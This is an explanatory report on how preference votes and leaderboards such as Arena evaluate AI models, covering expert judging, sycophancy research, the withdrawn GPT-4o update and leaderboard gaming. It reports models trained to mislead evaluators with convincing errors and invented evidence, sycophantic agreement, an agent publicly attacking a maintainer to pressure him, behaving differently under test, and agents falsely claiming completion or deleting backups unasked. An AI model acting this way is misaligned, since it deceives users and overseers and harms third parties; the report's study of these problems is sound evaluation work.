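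An automated judge also scored the same outputs. It ranked them in roughly the same order as the experts' average, with correlations of 0.777 for one set and 0.627 for the other, but its scores were 23.8 and 18.4 points higher. A difference like this may not change a ranking of models, but it could affect whether a model reaches a fixed passing score.

Preference comparisons avoid part of this problem, because a strict expert is usually strict with both answers. But experts can still have different priorities. One doctor may choose the more accurate answer, and another the one a patient is more likely to understand.

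An expert may need only a few hours to learn a scoring system, far less time than an annotator would need to learn medicine. A developer can give the annotator a verified answer instead. Anyone who knows that the correct volume is 7.5 ml can see that an answer of 8.5 ml is wrong. This works only if an expert has already answered the question, and it is less useful for an open request such as a treatment plan, where several answers could be good.

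### A test of brief training in 2021

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a little training could make online workers better at telling machine-written text from human writing. The workers read stories, news articles and recipes and said whether a person or GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had written each one. Without training, they were right 49.9% of the time, about the same as guessing.

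Clark and colleagues then gave new groups one of three kinds of training. Accuracy was 52% after written advice about what to look for, 55% after practice with three single texts that came with correct answers and explanations, and 53% after practice with pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-3. Only the improvement after practice with single texts was statistically significant, and it wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately.

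The practice texts changed what the workers paid attention to. In a sample of their comments, the share about content rose from 24.6% to 50.0%, while the share about form, such as grammar and style, fell from 47.1% to 32.5%. But focusing on a news article's content doesn't help much if the reader can't tell which statements are true. This may also be why a separate accuracy scale didn't significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments.

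These results are limited evidence about preference comparisons today, because the workers were identifying the author rather than choosing the better answer, and their training was much shorter than Elgaard and colleagues' four hours. Clark and colleagues suggest that longer training might work better.

### What researchers prefer in a scientific answer

Experts' votes don't always show the public's apparent preference for longer answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On Arena in 2024, by contrast, the same kind of length advantage raised the chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

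The two figures aren't directly comparable. Arena's covers every kind of prompt and uses a relative difference in length. Hou and colleagues also adjusted for how much of an answer's content was missing from the other answer. Such unique content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points per standard deviation. The researchers may therefore have liked longer answers when the extra words added something, much as people in an earlier experiment rejected padding.

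Researchers also preferred fewer citations but a wider range of sources. One standard deviation more citations lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 points, while the same increase in diversity raised it by 1.8 points. Hou and colleagues measured diversity with the formula

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. If three of its four citations go to the same paper, it scores only 0.81.

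The voters could open the cited sources, but their votes don't show whether they did. A researcher might prefer a varied list of sources because she checked them and found better evidence, or because the list looked more thorough. Hou and colleagues warn that experts can also judge citations superficially.

A smaller dataset in the same study gave a very different result for length. Among 169 votes by 31 PhD-level annotators, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a 21.4-point higher chance of winning. All of these votes compared the same two models, and the regression did not control for which model wrote each answer. If one model's answers were both longer and better, the regression would attribute the difference in quality to length. The result is still a good reason not to assume that experts are indifferent to length.

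Preferences about citations were similar in both datasets. The PhD-level annotators also tended to reject answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, though a careful reader could spot that problem without knowing the subject.

### When there is no answer key

Experts often have to judge work that nobody can yet prove right or wrong. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by a language model. The resulting benchmark is called *TASTE*, as is an unrelated graphic design study.

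The researchers had between six months and four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with the scores of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion. The table shows how often they agreed:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
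|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so discussion didn't make the researchers agree more overall. It seems to have helped them recognize which judgments others would share, though they were strongly confident in only 65 of their 353 preferences after discussion. The 68% figure is uncertain by at least 11 percentage points either way.

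For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. This is an estimate because many pairs combined proposals on different topics, and often no independent researcher had scored both.

The best language model in the August study, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. None of the other models matched them more often than chance could explain.

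The models had the same written scoring guide as the researchers. It told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals were written for the same question. Following written criteria is therefore a separate skill, and a model or a person who knows the subject may still fail at it.

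The 77% figure measures agreement, because nobody knew which proposals would lead to useful research. Ten people from two organizations in the same field may also share habits or fashions that researchers elsewhere would reject. If so, a model could score well on the benchmark by learning them.

### Grading work against a professional standard

Experts can grade answers against a fixed standard instead of comparing them with each other. In the scores behind *TASTE*, for example, a 1 meant a proposal was comparable to a typical language model's output, and a 5 meant it was comparable to one from a full-time AI safety researcher.

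Grades like these can show whether an answer is good enough to use, which a preference vote can't. Suppose a company has two models write reports on the same ten topics, and its staff prefer model A's report on eight of them. An experienced researcher then grades A's reports and finds that only one meets the standard the company expects of its employees. A is the better model, but the company would still have to rewrite nine of A's ten reports.

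The result depends on the standard, since a company that needs only first drafts might accept most of the same reports. A company choosing a model should therefore have experts grade a few of its own tasks by its own standard.

### What expert judgment costs

Whoever writes the criteria decides which differences a panel can report. In another of Ariakpomu's experiments, people compared brands of Jaffa cakes, small sponge cakes with orange jelly and chocolate. They rated how different each cake was overall from a reference cake and, in separate sessions, rated five flavors. One brand stood out much more in the overall comparison than in the combined flavor ratings. Ariakpomu suggests that people recognized the brand or noticed its appearance, which the flavor ratings didn't cover.

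A scoring guide for medical answers could omit an important criterion, such as whether the answer tells a nurse when to consult a doctor. A panel could then follow the guide perfectly and still give a high score to an answer without this advice. Letting experts use their own criteria avoids this gap but makes it harder to know what their votes mean. Hou and colleagues point out that developers often leave the criteria open and expect a reward model to learn them from the votes.

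Expert judges and the people who will use the model may also want different things. A pharmacist may find a step-by-step calculation tedious, while a student nurse needs it to understand the dose. Thomas and colleagues' best yogurt matched three of the panel's four targets exactly and missed the fourth by half a point, but this doesn't show that customers would enjoy it.

Expert judging also takes a lot of time. For each group of five questions in *TASTE*, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring proposals alone and an hour discussing them. With four researchers for each of the 45 questions, that comes to 90 hours of skilled work, or about one hour for every pair in the final benchmark. At that pace, experts couldn't check all of the more than nine million votes used in Arena's text ranking in November 2026.

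A developer can instead have experts check a random sample of ordinary votes. Suppose the experts check 200 votes and find 30 in which people chose an answer with a serious error over a correct one. The developer can then estimate that this happens in about 15% of votes, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. At half an hour per vote, the check takes 100 hours of expert time.

The overall rate doesn't show which models benefit from these mistakes. To find out whether one model wins unusually often with incorrect answers, the developer will need a larger sample of that model's wins. Experts could also concentrate on questions where errors are dangerous, such as those about drug doses, as long as the developer doesn't treat the error rate on those questions as the rate for all votes.

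## What happens when models are trained or selected to win votes

If experts find serious mistakes in 15% of past votes, that rate applies to the answers models gave at the time. If a developer then trains a model to win votes, or releases whichever version wins most often, the answers change and the old rate may no longer hold. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical pattern to break down when people use it to control something.

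### How selection buys polish

Suppose voters reward only correctness and polish. The models on a ranking site range from early chatbots to the newest ones, so they differ widely in how often they are right. Suppose also that differences in correctness alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 100 points, and that differences in polish, uncorrelated with correctness, would alone give a standard deviation of 15. The correlation between score and correctness is then 0.99, so votes are an excellent guide to which model is more often right.

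Now a developer makes 20 versions of one model and releases the one with the highest score. Correctness is hard to improve, so it varies by only 5 points among the versions, while polish is easy to change and still varies by 15. The voters are the same as before, but the correlation between score and correctness among these versions is only 0.32.

If the differences follow bell curves, the winning version will score about 30 points above the average one. Each quality contributes to that lead in proportion to the square of its standard deviation, which is 25 for correctness and 225 for polish. About 27 of the 30 points therefore come from polish and 3 from correctness. Choosing the most correct version instead would have gained about 9 points of correctness.

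Selection could even produce a model that is, on average, less correct than a version chosen at random. This would happen if the more polished versions tended to be less correct, with a correlation below about −0.33.

Training can go further than choosing among existing versions because it can make a model give answers it rarely gave before. Some of these answers may contain errors that are unusually hard to spot.

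### An experiment on convincing errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program that counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average).

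The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on Arena's votes and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. They didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train a third reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest official tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

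People then judged whether answers were correct, without knowing whether the model had written them before or after the training. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, Arena votes | Reading, judgments of arguments | Programming |
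|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved answers | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Share of judgments that were mistaken | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training with the reward model based on judgments of arguments, readers did worse than a coin toss. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so neither group was putting in less effort.

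After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test the students wrote.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' answers became more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from a reward that didn't match correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

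The reading task made errors especially hard to catch. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 15 minutes of reading, so nobody could check an argument thoroughly in three minutes. The models were also small and from around 2023, and people judged single answers instead of comparing two. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's votes can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in current models.

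### Whether labelers prefer agreement

Sycophancy means flattering people or agreeing with them when they should be corrected. For example, a chatbot is sycophantic if a nurse writes, "I make it 8.5 ml. Is that right?" and it says yes even though the figure is wrong.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested which of 23 features of an answer predicted labelers' choices in HH-RLHF, an early collection of comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors. Labelers also favored truthful answers, other things being equal.

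But an answer should agree with the user when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each answer agreed with them. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more than the other one, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

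| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morality or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore reasonable, but Arena's voters favored agreement most in the cases where it was least justified. The two answers in an Arena comparison usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways.

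*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that the bias is worse when people judge answers to their own questions, as Arena's voters do, because people who hold a misconception tend to prefer answers that repeat it. The figures only partly support this, since HH-RLHF's labelers chose as if they had written the requests themselves but showed little preference for agreement with invalid moral claims.

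### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. In the ideal form of reinforcement learning from human feedback,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the model confirms the nurse's wrong figure 20% of the time, and answers that confirm it win 55% of votes against answers that correct it. Training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 23%, but β = 10 raises it to 65%. If the model had agreed only 0.1% of the time to begin with, the rate would stay below 1% even at β = 10. A model that is already confident of the right answer is therefore much less vulnerable.

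Training doesn't always make agreement more common, even when agreement wins most votes. The effect of light training depends on average log-odds, so one very good correction can outweigh many mediocre ones. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of votes against each of nine ordinary corrections, but only 1% against a tenth that is exceptionally clear. It wins 54% of votes overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so light training would make agreement less common if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

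Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreement or correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favored it and rarer on the others. Training on preferences can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the prompt.

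### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

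A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer 1 point less than an honest one, while user ratings give it 2 points more. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favor it.

Users give a thumbs-up to one answer without comparing it to another, but comparisons also failed to stop the release. Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and how they used the model. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and launched anyway. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

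OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. The case is stronger evidence about the release decision than about the cause, because OpenAI had both favorable user data and a warning from experts, and chose to follow the data.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when user tests looked good.

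### Whether newer training methods help

Many developers now add a stage of training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A persuasive wrong answer gets no reward because the program checks whether it is correct. Wen and colleagues' test with true correctness suggests that this training should help with the problems being checked, but the benefit may not carry over to other conversations.

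Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. Two of them, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, learned first from example answers, then from preference comparisons, and finally from problems with checkable answers. The table shows their sycophancy scores as percentages.

| Test | Model | After example answers | After preference comparisons | After checkable problems |
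|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | OLMo 3 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | OLMo 3 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Training on checkable problems didn't fix this. Scores rose in five of the six cases, but by more than five points in only one.

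Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned from example answers, so preference comparisons were not its main source either. With the third model, SmolLM3, included, preference comparisons raised the sycophancy score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than labelers' preferences.

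The effects of preference training can be hard to separate from those of training on example answers, because developers often use answers from existing chatbots as examples. If those chatbots learned from people's votes to flatter, a new model could learn to flatter by copying them, before its own preference training begins.

Tests that challenge a model's answer can also be misleading. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that they don't separate how far a user's claim moves a model from how strongly the model favored its answer beforehand. Suppose a user's objection reduces the log-odds of a model's answer by 1. A model that gave its answer a 60% probability drops to 36% and switches, while one that gave it 90% drops only to 77% and doesn't switch. The second model looks less sycophantic, although the objection shifted the log-odds equally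 in both.

Replacing human labelers with language models doesn't necessarily remove the pressure on models to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to favor flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model turn them into grading criteria. A small model trained on criteria that emphasized these values wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played them down. Emphasizing randomly chosen values sometimes increased wrongful agreement and sometimes reduced it.

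They found a larger effect without any further training. When they put a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models.

Developers still use preference rewards alongside the newer methods. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, ends with a reward-model stage after separate training on reasoning and code. The developers subtract points for length, which discourages padding but wouldn't stop a short answer from confirming the nurse's wrong dose. They also warn that a higher reward doesn't always mean a better answer.

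### Llama 4 Maverick

A company can also use votes to choose which version of a model to advertise. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena. According to the launch text quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that score belonged to an "experimental chat version". The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

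An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version "to optimize for human preference".

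Style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain just a small part of the gap between the two versions. However, ranks can exaggerate differences because many models had similar scores.

The votes may have accurately shown which version people preferred, but the ranking misled buyers because they couldn't get the version that was ranked.

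Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed their uneven performance to early problems with the services running them. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

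### Private tests of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena in the month before it launched Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and enters its own models on Arena.

In its first response, which Willison found disappointing, Arena said it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. This policy stops a company from attaching a rejected version's score to another model, but the company can still test 27 versions and release the one with the highest score.

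The winner's score may be too high by luck. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Chance gives their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the highest score will be about 13 points too high on average. If that version collects 27,000 more votes after release and the site combines all 30,000, the expected error falls to about 1 point.

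To test the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary statistical noise because the margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a company that can choose between noisy scores will tend to choose one that is too high.

The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of up to about 100 points. Arena objected that the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this effect would disappear as new votes came in. Arena's estimate is close to the rough calculation above, so it is probably right about luck.

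But new votes don't remove real differences between versions. Two different versions of another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though their margins of error overlapped slightly. Arena argues that it is good to help companies find their best version, which is true if voters reward the qualities that users need. In the earlier example with 20 versions, however, 27 of the winner's 30 extra points came from polish, and more votes would only confirm its lead.

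Private testing also gives companies more of the prompts that Arena's voters write. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different amounts of Arena data and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on difficult Arena prompts | MMLU score |
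|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate without improving its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Arena pointed out that the comparison used only 500 fixed prompts and no human votes, so it doesn't show how much the model would have gained on Arena's site. The MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the improvement was superficial, because practice at conversation could make a model's answers more useful without teaching it new facts.

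Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every private score and limit each company to three private versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions privately, and Arena shares those scores only with the company. Arena does now publish a list of models it has retired from voting, which the researchers had also requested.

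Arena also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model collects enough new votes after its release. A company that wants a score on the public ranking shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model, a rule that would now apply to a case like Maverick's.

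## What a preference win shows about capability and about alignment

A win supports some conclusions much better than others, even when a buyer can get the exact version that voters ranked. Suppose a hospital choosing a model for its nurses sees that model B leads model A on a voting site. It might draw any of four conclusions, each of which depends on something besides the votes.

| Conclusion | What else has to be true | Weakest step |
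|---|---|---|
| Voters prefer B on these prompts | B's lead isn't due to luck or position | None, if there are enough votes |
| B will serve the nurses better | Nurses ask similar questions, and the answers people choose are the ones that help them | People vote before they find out whether an answer worked |
| B is more capable | The prompts are hard enough to separate the models, and voters can see which one did better | Voters often can't see it |
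| B is better aligned | B behaves equally well where voters can't see it | Votes contain very little information about that behavior |

The last two conclusions don't depend on the second. A more capable model could serve nurses worse if it explained everything at a specialist's level.

The first conclusion is usually safe on a site with millions of votes, but it applies only to that site's mix of prompts. Only about 3% of Compar:IA's prompts concern health and medicine, so a model could rank first there and still lose most comparisons on nurses' questions.

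### The case for people's own judgment

The argument for votes is that the person who asked a question knows best what it was for, while benchmark writers have to guess which tasks matter and what counts as a good answer. In its reply to critics, Arena described its mission as evaluation "grounded in real-world uses", and voters supply those uses by writing their own prompts.

Votes also limit experts' power to impose their taste. If nurses keep choosing answers that a panel of pharmacists rates poorly, the panel may have misunderstood what nurses need, and without the votes that mistake might go unnoticed.

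Fixed tests also lose value over time. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) quotes Arena's argument that a fixed benchmark fails once a model detects that it is being tested. Arena's voters keep submitting new questions, so developers have no answer key to train on, though they can still train on past prompts.

This argument is strong when the person asking is the best judge, as she is of whether an answer was clear, pleasant or relevant to her question. No benchmark can replace her judgment on those points. But her preference doesn't show that 8.5 ml is the right dose, and she may not know for months whether career advice was any good. To test whether people are better served by the answers they prefer, a site could ask some voters a week later whether they used the answer and how it turned out.

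### When votes reveal capability

A simple model shows when a more capable model will win more votes. Assume that whenever only one of two answers is correct, the correct one is B's. Let d be the share of prompts on which this happens, and c the share of those cases in which the voter can tell. If voters who can tell choose B, and all other votes split evenly, then

B's share of the votes = 50% + ½ × d × c

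These invented figures show how much the result depends on the prompts and the voters:

| Prompts | d | c | B's share | B's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages that voters can try out | 20% | 90% | 59% | 63 |
| Medical questions from the public | 20% | 30% | 53% | 21 |
| Easy questions | 2% | 90% | 51% | 6 |

B is right when A is wrong just as often in the first row as in the second, but its lead is three times as large in the row where most voters can see the difference. The last two leads are also small compared with the 43 points that one standard deviation of extra length added on Arena in 2024, so a longer answer from the less capable model could easily win.

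Votes work best for web development, because voters can open the page and click the buttons. In IT之家's rankings for the week ending September 6, 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 1507 for text and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1504, so they should split votes almost evenly. In web development, Fable 5.1 led by 133 points, enough to win 68% of votes. The top ten models spanned 15 points in text and 172 in web development.

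The formula predicts larger gaps when voters can check the result. But Fable 5.1 may have improved more at building websites than at conversation, which would raise d rather than c. A comparison site could distinguish these explanations by running automatic tests on the pages and counting how often voters chose the page that passed.

Voters judge only the part of a website they can see. A login form can work correctly while the site behind it stores passwords without encryption.

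Other tasks are too hard for most voters to judge. If two models each write a 15-page proof and one proof has a gap on page 12, few voters will find the gap. Votes on cover letters won't show which model can write proofs either, so a near tie is poor evidence that two models are equally capable.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows how much larger the gaps can be on longer work. It ranks agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and changing files. On November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon was seventh, 196 points behind Fable. In the text vote that week, according to IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Fable 5.2 was in a closely scored group from seventh to tenth.

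The index combines task completion with users' praise and complaints, how well they can steer the agent, and how reliably its commands run, so it doesn't measure capability alone. On task completion, Fable 5.2 was second, eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, so Fable's large overall lead must come from the other measures. Readers who only want to know which agent finishes the most tasks can use the task completion score.

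Votes roughly follow capability across a wide range of models, as Compar:IA's correlations with benchmarks suggest, but they are much less informative for choosing between two leading models.

### Facts that voters don't check

In July 2026, Arena compared votes with factual accuracy. It took a random sample of past comparisons, split the answers into individual claims and kept those verifiable on the web. A system of search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true. The answer with the higher average probability won the factual comparison, and a larger gap counted as a stronger win.

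The system checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons and judged 87% of them true. Models averaged five claims per answer. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would have no errors. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in answers to hard questions.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' factuality scores and their preference scores. Most of the models that ranked highest by votes lost points when Arena gave accuracy more weight. Anthropic's models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate.

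Arena now offers an optional ranking that combines the two. It chooses the scores that minimize

total error = (1 − w) × error in predicting votes + w × error in predicting fact checks

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores stable. The standard setting for w is 25%. Arena keeps votes in the formula because accuracy alone would reward models for saying nothing. An answer with no checkable claims ties with an accurate answer and beats an inaccurate one. A model that always replied "ask a pharmacist" would therefore never lose a factual comparison, but voters would reject it.

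Arena's main worry about style is that it can hide errors, and checking the claims addresses this more directly than style control does.

The method has an important weakness for a hospital, because averaging weights every claim equally. Suppose the system gives true claims a probability of 0.98 and false ones 0.02. An answer with 20 claims, of which only the dose is wrong, averages 0.93. An answer with five claims that gets the dose right but the year of the drug's approval wrong averages 0.79, so the method ranks it below the answer with the wrong dose.

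Accuracy also differs from honesty. A model can repeat a falsehood from its training data when it has no sign that the claim is false, or invent a figure that happens to be right. To test for honesty, a researcher has to compare what a model tells people with the information it had.

### What a single exchange can't show about alignment

If two models gave identical answers in every exchange voters see but behaved differently everywhere else, their results would differ only by chance, so no number of votes could show which one was aligned.

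An unaligned model could win every vote. If it had learned only to win, it would give the correct dose to a nurse who could check it and the most appealing answer to one who couldn't. An aligned model would sometimes have to give the second nurse a less appealing answer. Wen and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in an experiment where training a model on a reward based on Arena's votes made it more convincing but no more accurate.

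A response may also harm someone other than the voter. If a man asks how to read his partner's messages without her knowing, a refusal protects her, but only he votes. Arena's voters have strongly favored models that comply with requests, so a model can lose a comparison even when it was right to refuse.

Tests designed by someone other than the person asking can count both kinds of mistake, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that measures both, so a model can't do well simply by refusing everything. The index combines four public tests with one that uses common tricks to get around refusals.

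Agents can harm people who never took part in the conversation. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to accept it. If the agent's owner had been satisfied with its work and voted for it, that vote would not have reflected the harm to the maintainer.

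Long-term effects are just as hard for preference comparisons to capture. Every week for a year, a student may prefer a finished essay to advice on writing one, and end the year unable to write an essay. Each vote would accurately record what she wanted that day. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update also did well with users in the short term.

A model may behave differently when its situation looks like a test. Models in artificial tests often reason about whether the situation is real, so UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models reasoned about this much less often in the simulation. A preference vote has no comparable control, because it covers only an exchange that a person is about to judge.

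One possible defense of votes is that models that behave well in one way may also behave well in others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behavior, including honesty, manipulation and scheming. A single general factor explained much of the variation between models, similar to the one found in people's scores across different intelligence tests. If good behavior does generalize this way, the honesty voters see might help predict a model's conduct in situations hidden from them.

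That is a reason to expect some connection, but the general factor comes from scenarios designed to put models under pressure, and a study would still have to show that votes are related to it. Voters dislike refusals and like agreement, which suggests that the relationship may be weak, or even negative for some behaviors.

### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena introduced a separate measure of alignment, the Alignment Index, on October 8, 2026. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people gave agents real tasks. IT之家 lists three behaviors that the index covers: actions the user didn't ask for, statements or facts attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task, which Arena calls "deceptive completion".

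Suppose a nurse manager asks an agent to fix a spreadsheet that converts doses into volumes, then test it on 20 old orders. The finished spreadsheet looks neat, and the agent's report is clear and friendly. The manager would probably be pleased, even if all three problems had occurred:

| Behavior | What the agent did | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized action | Deleted last year's backup to save space | Compare its commands with the manager's instructions |
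| False attribution | Cited the hospital's guideline for a rounding rule that it found on a blog | Compare its report with the guideline and the pages it opened |
| False claim of completion | Reported 20 successful tests after running 12 | Compare its report with the tests it actually ran |

Unlike an ordinary chat answer, an agent's work leaves a record of the commands it ran. An evaluator can use this record to find problems the user missed, without asking whether the user liked the result. Arena, for example, calculates its main agent ranking from Agent Mode sessions rather than from pairwise votes.

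The number of tests an agent ran is easy to check in the record, but whether the agent had permission for an action often depends on context. Deleting a temporary file that the agent created is usually fine even if nobody mentioned it, while deleting a backup is not. A false attribution may also be impossible to confirm if the original source isn't in the record.

Detection errors matter a great deal when misbehavior is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions contain a false claim of completion. A checker that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions will produce 90 correct flags and 99 false ones. More than half of its flags would be wrong, so evaluators need to review a sample by hand.

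The sessions may also be too few to rule out rare disasters. If Arena divided them evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A model that never deleted a backup in those sessions could still delete one as often as about once in 1,100 sessions, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would lose about nine backups a day.

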